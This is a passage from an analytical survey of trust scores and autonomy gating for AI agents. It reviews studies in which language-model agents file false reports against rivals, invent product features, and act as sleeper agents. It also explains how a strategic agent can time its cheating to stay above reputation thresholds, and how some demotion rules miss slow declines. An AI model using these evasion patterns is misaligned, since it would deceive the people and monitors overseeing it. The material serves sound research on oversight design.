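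Separate scores are harder to use than a single score because users have to read all of them. A buyer comparing fifty agents wants a ranking, and a program that grants permissions needs a rule for combining the classes. Each class also has less data, and the class for the most severe failures usually has the least.

### A cap that successes cannot offset

A weighted average of several measures has the opposite problem from a heavy failure penalty, because it limits how much any single failure can lower the score. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's run from 0 to 100 on ten measures, such as planning, memory and security, and averages them with fixed weights. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent with a security score of zero and perfect scores elsewhere would get 92.

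The proposed remedy is to cap the overall score at 30 if the score for security, for faithfulness to what the tools reported, or for sticking to the expected steps is 29.9 or lower, however well the agent plans. For a shop that wants to know whether an agent is safe to use, the capped score is much more useful than a 92.

However, the cap can make a tiny difference in one score change the overall score drastically. With perfect scores elsewhere, an agent with 30.0 for security gets 94.4 overall, and one with 29.9 gets 30. Language models do some of the grading, so the security score is unlikely to be precise enough to justify that gap. The cap also covers only three measures. An agent that scores zero for keeping to the user's original instructions, for example because an attacker's text replaced them, could still get 85 if those three measures didn't detect the attack.

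Averaging across tasks can also hide a failure again, even when the score for the failed task is capped. Nag and colleagues rank five language models by their mean scores over nine tasks. A model capped at 30 on one task and perfect on the other eight would have a mean of 92.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) has a stricter version. It distinguishes eleven kinds of failure, including leaked data, overbroad tools and missing human approval. Where these are hard limits, every one must be at zero before a system may use a weighted sum for anything. By contrast, *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) avoids sharp drops. It subtracts weighted penalties from 100, so drift, with a full penalty of 100 and a weight of 0.3, lowers the score by at most 30 points. The reasons given are that vendors must agree on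 how a score came about and that one misconfiguration should not reduce it to zero. These are good reasons for a routine fault, but a small deduction is hard to defend when a tool has just opened a part of the network it should have stayed out of.

A cap on a running record also needs a rule for when it is lifted, which AgentAudit doesn't need because it grades finished runs. Suppose the shop caps an agent after any severe error, and a very good agent makes one in 10,000 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, it will hit the cap about every ten days. An equally good agent with a tenth of the work would hit it about every hundred days and look far safer. How often an agent hits the cap mostly reflects how busy it is, so the cap is a poor measure of reliability, though it is useful as an alarm that prompts a person to look at the case.

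### Putting the harm in the loss

The cleanest solution is to keep the cost of failure out of the estimate. The shop estimates how often the agent fails, giving every failure a weight of 1, and records what a failure costs separately. It combines the two only when it decides whether to review the agent's work.

Suppose a review costs $2 and always catches the mistake, and a failure that slips through costs $1,000. If the agent fails at rate q, skipping the review saves $2 and loses $1,000 × q on average. Skipping pays only if

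1,000 × q < 2

so the failure rate must be below 0.2 percent. The threshold changes with the stakes:

| Cost of a failure | Skipping review pays below a failure rate of | Successes without a failure needed for the beta score to show this |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4% | 24 |
| $200 | 1% | 99 |
| $1,000 | 0.2% | 499 |
| $5,000 | 0.04% | 2,499 |

If reviewers catch only four mistakes in ten, a review is worth less, and the threshold for the $1,000 failure rises to 0.5 percent. For several kinds of failure, the shop multiplies the rate of each kind by its cost and adds the results. Agent A's failures cost an average of $5 per unreviewed request (10 percent of $50) and Agent B's cost $5.50 (1 percent of $550), so at $2 a review the shop should check both.

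An unweighted score has practical advantages over a severity-weighted one. Two shops with different costs can share the same record, whereas a weighted score reflects somebody else's costs. An unweighted score is also easy to check. If agents that score 0.99 fail 3 percent of the time, something is wrong with the feedback. A weighted score of 0.91 doesn't directly predict a failure rate, so it can't be checked this way.

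Designers implicitly put a price on a leaked medical file when they choose a weight and a threshold, even though some will object that it can't be priced. A weight of 3 and a threshold of 0.98 let an agent work alone if its failure rate is below about 0.68 percent. That cutoff is right only if a failure costs as much as 148 reviews, or $296 at $2 per review. If that figure seems absurd for a medical file, the weight or the threshold is wrong, and it is better to find that out beforehand.

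A stronger objection is that averages are the wrong way to think about ruin. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but a shop could survive only the $1,000 loss. For failures it could not survive, the shop needs a hard limit on what the agent can do, which no estimate or weight can replace. For all other failures, it seems clearly better to leave the estimate unweighted and account for harm in the loss, with separate counts for each kind of failure where there is enough data.

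### Who chooses the weights

Nearly all of these designs use weights chosen by hand, including the failure weight of 3 in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*. That system does learn a separate set of weights from observed failures. These determine how much each of five kinds of trust, such as reliability of claims or fit with a role, counts towards the total. The published test used simulated failures and a simulated agent.

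*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a memory store that several agents share, adds 0.01 to 0.02 to an agent's trust score for good signs and subtracts 0.02 to 0.03 for bad ones, such as writing something that contradicts earlier entries. Bhardwaj made the amounts unequal on purpose but doesn't derive them from anything. In his tests, malicious agents scored 0.05 and honest ones 0.95. However, those tests used a beta score that starts at 0.667, while the published amounts belong to a rule that starts at 1 and adds or subtracts, so the tests are little help in judging whether 0.03 is the right deduction.

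*DynaTrust* comes closest to tuning the penalty. Its designers searched systematically for the best settings but don't report the value of the penalty factor. Their results show that keeping a history is useful. Isolating an agent after a single failed check blocked 94.8 percent of attacks but wrongly flagged 15.3 percent of harmless tasks, while *DynaTrust* blocked 92.4 percent and wrongly flagged 2.2 percent. The designers tested the history's contribution by removing the whole trust update, but they didn't test the update with failures at weight 1, so the benefit may not come from the penalty at all.

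Other papers acknowledge that their weights are guesses. Nag and colleagues write that theirs "remain to be calibrated empirically", and *KYA* also leaves calibration to future work. *KYA* calls attempts to use a forbidden tool the strongest single signal of misbehavior, yet it deducts only 3 points for one, a fifth of its largest deduction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of different failures by four criteria: how far the harm could spread, whether it can be undone, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether anyone could have noticed in time. The criteria are sensible, but the paper states that the ratings are its authors' own judgements.

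None of these 2025 and 2026 designs reports a failure weight fitted to real errors or losses. Guo and Yang did fit theirs to data on how people felt about drones.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which tests language models that grade other models' safety, describes how weights might be properly calibrated, although its own weights are also guesses made in advance. Researchers would collect many cases where experts had established the right answer, choose the weights that produced the fewest or least harmful wrong decisions, and then test those weights on new cases from other settings. The shop could do something similar with a year of refunds. If it knew how often each kind of mistake happened and what each one cost, it could put those figures straight into the loss calculation and wouldn't need a failure weight.

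## Whether heavier penalties stop agents that mix good and bad conduct

A loss calculation based on last year's refunds assumes that the agent's failures are mistakes. But an agent or operator that knows how the score works can fail on purpose and choose when. Heavier penalties might therefore be justified for a second reason, if they make cheating unprofitable, even though a failure weight makes the score a worse estimate of the success rate.

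### How much cheating paid in simulated markets

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) built a simulated market to test whether sellers could beat the trust systems of the time. Each run had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a plan. An honest seller made 25 cents on each dollar of sales, while a seller who cheated shipped nothing and kept the whole dollar. Buyers always reported truthfully, but they took 14 days to find out they had paid for nothing.

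The five systems worked differently:

- With Tran and Cohen's system, each buyer learned only from its own purchases.
- The beta reputation system pooled every buyer's reports and gave successes and failures equal weight.
- TRAVOS also used the beta score, but buyers asked others only when they had too little experience of their own.
- Yu and Singh's system kept a separate measure of how much a buyer didn't know.
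- Basic Trunits required a seller to hold enough units of trust to cover the value of each sale. Honest sales earned more units, and cheating forfeited the ones behind that sale.

The table shows the average cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's.

| System | Cheats at random | Honest on small sales, cheats on large ones | Honest for 45 days, cheats for 15, opens a new account | Always cheats, keeps opening new accounts |
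|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% | 139% | 5,573% |
| Beta | 63% | 126% | 59% | 229% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% | 74% | 310% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% | 270% | 263% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% | 101% | 292% |

Designers usually tested their systems against random cheats, and four of the five systems passed that test. The cheats in the last two columns depend on free identity resets. The second column matters most here because the cheat it describes needs no new account. This cheat keeps up a minimum ratio of honest to dishonest sales and saves its cheating for expensive goods.

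Under the beta system, this cheat sold 20 percent less than an honest seller but made 26 percent more profit. Given the margins, it must have delivered nothing for about 19 cents of every dollar buyers paid. The score counted each sale once, whatever its value, so many small honest sales outweighed a few large thefts. Only Basic Trunits made this strategy unprofitable, because it scaled the gain or loss of trust to the value of the sale.

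Cheats didn't need to know which system they faced. When they ran several of these strategies at once under separate accounts, they made between 2.9 and 68 times an honest seller's profit. The market had an unusually high share of dishonest sellers, two for every honest one, which probably made it harder for buyers to find good sellers. On the other hand, Kerr and Cohen picked the cheats' settings arbitrarily and never tuned them.

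Earlier researchers also had to program every cheat by hand, which is no longer necessary. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, had the language model GPT-4o play both buyers and sellers. To make a profit, sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. They found and exploited the weaknesses of a market that relied on ratings alone. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if the claim proved false.

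### A fixed penalty sets a price for cheating

A year after Kerr and Cohen, Salehi-Abari and White studied a simpler cheat in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*. Their con-man behaves well until its score reaches a threshold, cheats once, and then behaves well until the score recovers. If each recovery takes the same number of good acts as the one before, the con-man can repeat this cycle forever. They proved that this is possible under four kinds of trust model, including the beta score.

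With the beta score and a threshold T, each cheat costs T/(1 − T) good acts. That is 4 at a threshold of 0.8 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. The proof extends easily to a failure weight. One failure adds w to the failure count, so the score returns to T once the agent has added θ successes such that θ/(θ + w) = T. This gives

θ = w × T / (1 − T)

| Threshold | Good acts per cheat, w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 10 |
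|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 27 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 57 | 190 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 147 | 490 |

A fixed penalty weight limits how often an agent can cheat but does not stop it from cheating. With a heavier weight, the agent needs more good acts to offset each cheat, but that number does not rise with repeated cheating. The good acts may also be little burden, since they are ordinary paid work. If the shop's agent handles 1,000 requests a day under the strictest rule in the table, it can steal about twice a day indefinitely.

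Another of the four models, an early rule by Yu and Singh, already penalizes failure more heavily than it rewards success. Each good act closes a fraction a of the gap between the score and 1, and each bad act divides the gap by 1 − b. The con-man therefore needs ln(1 − b)/ln(1 − a) good acts to recover from each bad one. In the harshest of Salehi-Abari and White's simulations, a was 0.025 and b was 0.35, 14 times as large. The con-man needed 18 good acts after each cheat and regained its threshold every time. AGENTCAP has the same weakness, since an agent at the starting score needs the same 79 normal outcomes to recover from every anomaly.

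The other two models, FIRE and Regret, give recent conduct more weight. In FIRE, a shorter memory made the score fall further after each cheat but also recover faster. The con-man needed 5 good acts to recover with the shortest memory tested and 8 with the longest. It has to know the settings of FIRE and of Yu and Singh's rule to work out the fewest good acts it needs after each cheat, but it can exploit Regret and the beta score without knowing anything about them.

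### A penalty that grows with each offence

The fifth model, called AER, starts from Yu and Singh's rule and makes it stricter after every cheat. It multiplies a by 1 − b, so later good acts earn less, and it moves b a tenth of the way towards 1, so later cheats cost more. With a starting at 0.1 and b at 0.2, Salehi-Abari and White's formula gives these prices:

| Cheat | Good acts needed to recover |
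|---|---|
| 1st | 4 |
| 2nd | 8 |
| 3rd | 15 |
| 4th | 30 |
| 5th | 66 |
| 6th | 159 |
| 8th | 1,214 |
| 10th | More than 13,000 |

A proof shows that no single cycle length lets the con-man exploit AER forever. The con-man can still return to the threshold after any cheat if it behaves well for long enough, so AER makes cheating increasingly rare but does not end it.

This approach works poorly for honest agents that make mistakes. An agent that gets one request in 100 wrong has about 99 good acts between failures. From its sixth failure on, it needs more than that to recover, so its score keeps falling. In the shop, the sixth failure would come after about 600 requests, before the end of the first day. The paper's simulations had one con-man and one agent scoring it, so they could not reveal this problem.

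### Penalizing the change instead of the failure

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, had tried another approach in 2005. Their score combines an agent's current conduct, its past conduct and the difference between the two:

score = α × current + β × past + γ × (current − past)

The method uses a larger γ when conduct gets worse than when it improves. In one experiment, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for a decline and 0.05 for an improvement. In one period, the score of an agent with a perfect past that suddenly does everything wrong falls from 1 to 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2), while the score of one with a terrible past that suddenly does everything right rises from 0 to only 0.25.

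If an agent's conduct is steady, its current and past conduct are equal, so the last term is zero and the score is its success rate. An agent that is consistently right 90 percent of the time scores 0.9, whereas a failure weight of 3 would give it 0.75. This is an advantage over a failure weight, at least when each period contains enough tasks to measure the success rate well. With only a few tasks per period, bad luck would count as a decline.

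Srivatsa and colleagues measured the penalty for cheating as the amount by which an agent's average conduct exceeded its average score. An agent that alternated between good and bad conduct received almost no penalty under an ordinary average, but a substantial one under their rule. Of the four patterns they tried, switching at regular intervals drew the smallest penalty. Changing gradually drew a penalty 1.36 times as large, because the agent benefited less from its good reputation as its conduct worsened.

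### Escalating penalties among language models

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, by Ye and Steinhardt, tests growing penalties on language models in three simulated environments. In the first, marketing agents post about products and compete for the votes of simulated users. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. In the third, fishing companies share a lake and can wipe out the fish by taking too many. Each environment has rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents can report one another for breaking them. An agent removed by the system earns nothing for the rest of the run.

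Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents in four ways. They trained some on unrelated harmful material (bad advice and insecure code). They gave others a prompt that told them to win at all costs, hinted that they could misuse reports, or openly told them to use reports as a weapon. This made 12 settings, and they ran each for 15 rounds with 8 random seeds.

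At first, any report removed the agent it named. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the bad agents trained on harmful material filed many false reports against rivals, although nobody had trained them to. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the same bad agents mostly filed truthful reports, presumably because removing agents that overfished left more fish for them.

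Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a score for how reliable its reports were. A small language model checks a report only when the combined scores of the agents accusing the same target reach 2/3. A new agent starts at 2/3, so its word alone is enough, but a discredited agent needs others to back it up. If an agent has filed v valid reports and f false ones, its score is

(v + 2) / (v + 3 + penalty)

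The three update rules differ only in the penalty:

- equal weight: f
- fixed weight of 3: 3 × f
- escalating: 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f), so the first false report counts 3, the second 6 and the third 9

These are the scores of an agent whose reports are half true and half false:

| Reports filed | Equal weight | Fixed weight of 3 | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
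| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| In the long run | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under the fixed weight, the half-honest agent's score settles at 0.25, and the agent can keep lying at the same rate without lowering it further. Under escalation, its score never settles. Escalation also limits an agent that lies as often as it can while keeping its score above a chosen minimum. To keep a score of at least 2/3 over 1,200 reports, an agent can file 400 false ones under equal weights, 171 under the fixed weight and only 19 under escalation.

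The next table shows how well each method removed bad agents while keeping good ones. A result of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. "Expel" means the system checks every report and removes any agent whose report fails.

| Environment and bad agents | Check every report | Expel false reporters | Equal weight | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, trained on harmful material | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
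| Marketing, told to win | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given a hint | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained on harmful material | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, given a hint | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to misuse reports | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
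| Fishing, trained on harmful material | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, given a hint | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and beat the equal-weight rule in 10. Expelling false reporters at once worked best in five of the six settings where the prompt suggested or ordered false reports. But it did worse than chance against the chatbots trained on harmful material, because it also expelled good agents for honest errors. If an operator doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect, the escalating rule looks like the safer choice.

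It is less clear that the growth of the penalty caused the improvement. The simulations compared escalation with equal weights but not with the fixed weight of 3, so a fixed penalty might have done as well over 15 rounds. In a smaller test with four seeds, Ye and Steinhardt varied the first step of the escalating penalty. A first step of 3 was best in six of nine settings, and a first step of 1 was never best. However, in one setting the results went from 4.43 to 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 as the penalty rose, which they attributed to chance. Chance could also explain several of the settings where 3 narrowly beat 1.

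These scores rate agents as reporters of other agents' violations. They don't rate the agents' own work or decide what the agents may do. Under the escalating rule, a false report never gets the reporting agent removed and only makes its later reports count for less. Using the result to support escalating penalties on an agent's autonomy is therefore an inference. The same formula could be used for refunds, but the system can check a doubtful report before acting on it, whereas an unsupervised agent has already paid out the money by the time anyone records a failure.

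The mathematical results also assume that an agent lies at a constant rate. Ye and Steinhardt note that a rule that stops such agents might still fail against one that adapts to its current score or coordinates with others.

### What escalation costs an honest agent

Escalation responds to the number of failures, and an honest agent that works long enough will have many. Here is a reporter that is wrong 1 percent of the time:

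| Reports filed | False reports | Fixed weight of 3 | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 6,600 | 66 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 66,000 | 660 | 0.97 | 0.09 |

The agent is equally reliable in every row, but after 66,000 reports its score is lower than the half-honest agent's was after ten. Fifteen rounds were too few for this to matter in the simulations, but in the shop, the score of an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day with a 1 percent error rate would fall to 0.5 within a week. As with a cap on severe errors, the busiest agents would be penalized most, and they are often the ones the shop most wants to keep.

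### Forgiveness and what it reopens

Letting old failures lapse would help agents that make occasional errors, but it would also allow the con-man's cycle to resume. If the shop cancelled one past failure for every 50 successes, an agent with a 1 percent error rate would rarely have more than one or two on its record. But an agent that steals once in every 51 requests could also keep its record clean.

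Because the score depends only on recorded outcomes, any rule that keeps an honest agent with a 1 percent error rate in good standing must do the same for an agent that cheats 1 percent of the time in the same pattern. The size of the failures can distinguish the two agents. An honest agent makes mistakes on difficult requests, whatever their value, while a cheating agent picks the $5,000 refund. A limit on the value of each refund, or a trust requirement that rises with the value, as in Basic Trunits, restricts the large refunds that a cheating agent would target.

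A reputation system also forgives bad conduct once its memory no longer covers it. Srivatsa and colleagues tested memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods against an agent that switched between good and bad conduct every 10 periods. The cost to the agent rose in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02, roughly tripling once the memory was longer than the 10 periods between switches. An agent that knows the length of the memory can adjust its cycle to match. Srivatsa and colleagues also found a way to extend the memory with little storage, by keeping detailed records of recent periods and coarser averages of older ones. Eight numbers then cover 256 periods. An agent can still erase its past by behaving well for 256 periods, but with a plain memory of 10 periods, it needed only 10 good periods to recover from 100 bad ones.

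Another kind of forgiveness is to penalize only failures above the rate that honest agents would have anyway. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using a simulated market where language models wrote product listings and often invented features to win sales. Penalties could be based only on customers' complaints, some of which were mistaken. A heavy penalty for every complaint reduced honest sellers' sales by 9 percent, while a penalty only for complaints above the usual rate of mistaken ones did not reduce their sales. A dishonest seller could exploit this allowance by staying just within it, but the models did this badly when told to try. They invented 47 to 77 percent of the features they added, and their reputations collapsed.

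The penalty protected buyers because sellers with poor reputations sold less, but it hardly changed how much the models lied. They became more honest only when software added a note, after their score fell, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the fall. They started lying again whenever their reputation recovered, unless the reminder was lasting. A lasting reminder cut the rate of invented features by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most. The experiment used older models, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini, and newer ones may work out for themselves that lying lowers their score. But a penalty can only deter an agent or operator that notices it and changes its conduct in response.

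### Agents that behave well and then turn

Sleeper agents behave well until they turn harmful, rather than alternating between good and bad conduct, so their records give no warning. *DynaTrust*, by Li and colleagues, tests a defence against sleepers in teams of agents that write code. The researchers mixed ordinary programming tasks with triggers for harmful behavior, at a ratio of five to one, and ran the teams on four software frameworks with five language models.

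A small model first checks each instruction that one agent sends to another. If it flags the instruction as doubtful, a jury of other agents votes on whether to block it, and votes from jurors with higher trust scores count more. The result then updates the sender's failure-weighted beta score. If the score falls below 0.3, the system isolates the agent and replaces it with a clean copy.

The full system blocked 92.4 percent of attacks on average, compared with 48.7 percent for AgentShield, an earlier defence that evaluates each message without any history. The teams completed 84.9 percent of ordinary tasks, almost the same as with no defence, but only 66.5 percent when a single failed check was enough to isolate an agent. Keeping a score also helped the system distinguish attacks from accidents. Without score updates, it blocked 75 to 88 percent of attacks, depending on the framework and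 model, and wrongly flagged 4 to 11 percent of harmless tasks. With the updates, it blocked 85 to 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4 percent of harmless tasks.

The heavy penalty was slow to remove an agent that mixed good and bad conduct. Li and colleagues followed one sleeper agent through a 100-turn run with 20 attacks. Its score dropped at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between, and the system didn't isolate it until turn 69. Until then, its team depended on checks of individual messages to stop its attacks. Li and colleagues write that a single clear violation is enough to cause "rapid trust collapse", which is hard to reconcile with this case.

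Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, also combine a record with a check of the current work. Ten agents answer the same question, and the system weights each answer by the agent's reputation and the answer's apparent quality. They tested it on programming tasks with three malicious agents that built up a good reputation before attacking. The system beat the best of seven other methods in five of eight conditions, tied in two and lost in one. The gains were between one and three percentage points on 100 tasks, or at most three more correct programs. That is weak evidence for this design, but the reason for checking current work is sound, since you can't tell from an agent's past successes that its latest answer is wrong.

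## How a score is turned into an autonomy level

A score affects what an agent may do only once a rule links scores to permissions. The simplest rule sets a cut-off score for each permission, as in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gate. The shop can take its cut-off from the loss calculation. If a failure costs $200 and a review costs $2, the cut-off is a 99 percent success rate.

### Margins and waiting periods

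A single cut-off works badly for an agent whose score is close to it. Suppose the shop sets the cut-off at 0.85 for an agent with 18 successes and 2 failures, which scores 0.864. One failure lowers the score to 0.826, and the agent loses its autonomy. Four successes raise it to 0.852, and the agent gets its autonomy back. Another failure lowers it to 0.821. The level has changed three times in six requests, although the score has stayed within a range of 0.05.

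One remedy is to set a higher cut-off for promotion than for demotion. If the shop promotes at 0.90 and demotes below 0.80, the agent above keeps its level throughout. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid repeatedly switching the heating on and off. *Eureka* (2026), a design for AI systems that do scientific research, derives a limit on the number of switches when the two cut-offs differ. Its systems switch between general and specialized ways of working rather than between permissions, but noise near a cut-off can cause needless switching in both cases.

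The shop could also wait until the score has passed the cut-off several times in a row, but this helps only if each reading brings new evidence. After 200 tasks, three successive beta scores share 200 outcomes, and the third includes only two more than the first, so if luck has made one of them too high, the others will be too high as well. Weber and Taneja avoid this by checking separate batches of work for promotion, so no output counts twice.

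Most designers make promotion slow and demotion fast, because a wrongly promoted agent loses money while a wrongly demoted one only takes up staff time. But if an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and each review costs $2 in staff time, one day of wrongful demotion costs the shop $2,000. Weber and Taneja therefore demote an agent when its correction rate over a batch is too high, not after a single mistake.

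A high correction rate can have several causes. If the agent has got worse, Weber and Taneja would restore an earlier version and review more of its work. If the staff have changed how they work, the agent needs new examples. If the shop has changed its standards, somebody has to revise the scoring. In each case the agent's answers no longer match what the shop wants, so it seems right to demote it while somebody finds the cause.

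### One level for each skill

Larsen and Moghaddam assign an autonomy level to each skill instead of each agent. At "shadow" the agent only writes drafts, and at "assist" a person approves each one. At "autonomous-sampled" the agent acts and a person checks a sample of its work, and at "full" it acts freely, subject to a later audit. A sales agent could have full autonomy to judge whether a caller is a likely customer, but be limited to drafting contract terms in the same call.

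The skill's file stores its autonomy level in a field that no language model may edit, and ordinary software checks the level before the agent takes any action outside the company. The software doesn't check the content of the action, so an agent with permission to email customers passes the check whatever the email contains.

Users also seem to want different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) asked 20 students to use a general-purpose agent for five tasks. Their wish to approve the agent's actions averaged 4.65 for a task involving email and between 2.50 and 2.85 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. The sample is small, and the ratings measure what the students were comfortable with, not what was safe.

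Separate levels for each skill make sense for competence but less so for misconduct. If the agent sends customer data to a stranger, the shop shouldn't leave the agent's refund permissions in place, because a hijacked agent may misuse any permission it has. Zhang and Zhang point out that evidence of competence doesn't show that an agent can resist being hijacked. The shop could promote the agent one skill at a time but lower all its levels at once if it shows any sign of misconduct.

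### A rule that responds to sudden declines

Designers seldom measure how their promotion and demotion rules behave. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, did so for a rule called the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP. It combines three inputs, each between 0 and 1, into a measure of how ready an agent is for authority:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

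Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide readiness into six levels, from 0 to 5. After each observation, the rule does one of three things:

- If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last observation, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new readiness.
- Otherwise, if readiness has been at least 0.05 above the next cut-off for three observations in a row, the agent goes up one level.
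- Otherwise, the level stays the same.

No agent can earn level 5, the top level, because promotion to it requires a readiness of 0.85, and an agent with perfect trust, perfect stability and no risk reaches only 0.80. Shihab and colleagues chose the weights and cut-offs by hand and attached no permissions to the levels.

The test of the rule used 100 simulated runs of 100 intervals each, without a real agent. Trust, stability and risk varied slightly for the first 40 intervals. Then trust and stability dropped and risk jumped. Conditions gradually improved from interval 60. In a typical run, readiness might fall from 0.52 (level 3) to 0.22 (level 1).

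Shihab and colleagues mainly compared TRAP's rule with a symmetric rule, which requires three observations in a row to move an agent one level in either direction. They also tried TRAP's rule with only trust or only risk as input.

| Rule | Intervals before demotion | Intervals from start of recovery to first promotion | Share of promotions during recovery with trust below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
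| TRAP | 0.00 | 10.72 | 55.5% |
| Symmetric | 2.00 | 17.14 | 48.0% |
| Trust only | 0.00 | 15.13 | 50.5% |
| Risk only | 0.00 | 2.28 | 79.5% |

In every run, TRAP demoted the agent in the same interval as the decline. When risk was the only input, the rule granted much too much autonomy, and nearly a quarter of its promotions came during the decline.

TRAP's faster recovery is less impressive than it looks, because 10.72 intervals is the time until an agent's first promotion, not until it regains its old level. TRAP and the symmetric rule use the same promotion test, so TRAP can promote an agent sooner only if it has demoted the agent further.

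Suppose an agent's readiness falls from 0.52 to 0.32. TRAP lowers the agent to level 1, from which promotion requires a readiness of 0.40. The symmetric rule lowers it only to level 2, because 0.32 is within the 0.05 margin below that level's cut-off of 0.35. Under either rule, the agent needs a readiness of 0.55 to return to level 3. Its first promotion comes sooner under TRAP, but only to level 2. In 65 of the 99 runs where both rules promoted the agent, they did so at the same time.

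Raising the promotion margin from 0.03 to 0.07 delayed the first promotion from 9.18 to 12.57 intervals, and requiring four observations instead of two delayed it from 9.48 to 11.74. Changing the demotion trigger from a drop of 0.05 to a drop of 0.15 did not affect recovery.

### What happens in a slow decline

Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals between the start of the decline and the start of recovery the agent spent at a higher level than its readiness justified:

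| Length of decline | TRAP | Symmetric | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

When readiness declined slowly, TRAP was about as useful as having no demotion rule. It demoted the agent in only 4 of the 300 slow runs, all of them 5-interval declines that included one drop of more than 0.10. The total for the 20-interval decline is lower only because readiness took longer to fall below the agent's level.

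The cause is the demotion test, which depends on how fast readiness falls, not how low it is. A fall of 0.31 over five intervals averages about 0.06 per interval, which is too little to trigger a demotion. An agent's readiness could fall from 0.70 (level 4) to 0.16 (level 0) in six steps of 0.09, and the agent would still have all its level 4 authority.

This kind of test would work even worse with an ordinary beta score. Once an agent has six recorded outcomes, no single failure can lower its beta score by more than 0.10. If the shop updated the score after every refund and used TRAP's demotion test, it would never demote an established agent.

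The obvious fix is to add a second test that demotes an agent whose readiness stays too low for its level, however slowly that readiness fell. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the two tests but have not evaluated the combination.

As a rough example, suppose the second test lowers an agent's level after three observations in a row at least 0.05 below that level's lower edge, and an agent at level 4 starts with a readiness of 0.70 and loses 0.03 per interval. The test would lower the agent to level 3 when readiness reached 0.52, and to level 2 when it reached 0.37. The agent would have too much authority for most of the decline, but never by more than one level. It could also stay one level too high indefinitely if its readiness settled just below a cut-off, at 0.62 for example.

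Weber and Taneja's demotion rule already has a test of this kind, since it depends on how high the correction rate is, not how suddenly it rose. Factories have combined both kinds of test for decades. In 1982, Lucas evaluated a quality control scheme that keeps a running total of deviations from a target to detect small shifts, and sets limits on individual measurements to detect large shifts faster. The combination performed about as well as a more complicated method. This result is encouraging, but a strategic agent might change its behavior to avoid the alarm, which a machine part doesn't do.

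### Why identical agents can have different levels

TRAP's levels also depend on an agent's history (path dependence), so two agents in the same condition can have different authority. Suppose two agents start at level 4 with a readiness of 0.70, and both end up at 0.30. One falls there in a single interval and drops to level 1. The other gets there in five steps of 0.08 and stays at level 4. They remain three levels apart for as long as both stay at 0.30.

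Shihab and colleagues summarize an earlier study that compared the autonomy levels of agents with the same trust, stability and risk values but different histories. At all 50 combinations of values it measured, such agents could end up three levels apart. For example, with trust at 0.68, stability at 0.76 and risk at 0.16, one agent was at level 0 and another at level 3.

Part of that gap would close if conditions stayed the same. Readiness in this example is 0.536, so under the published rule the lower agent would rise to level 2 within six more observations. It could not rise further, because reaching level 3 requires a readiness of 0.55, but the other agent could stay at level 3.

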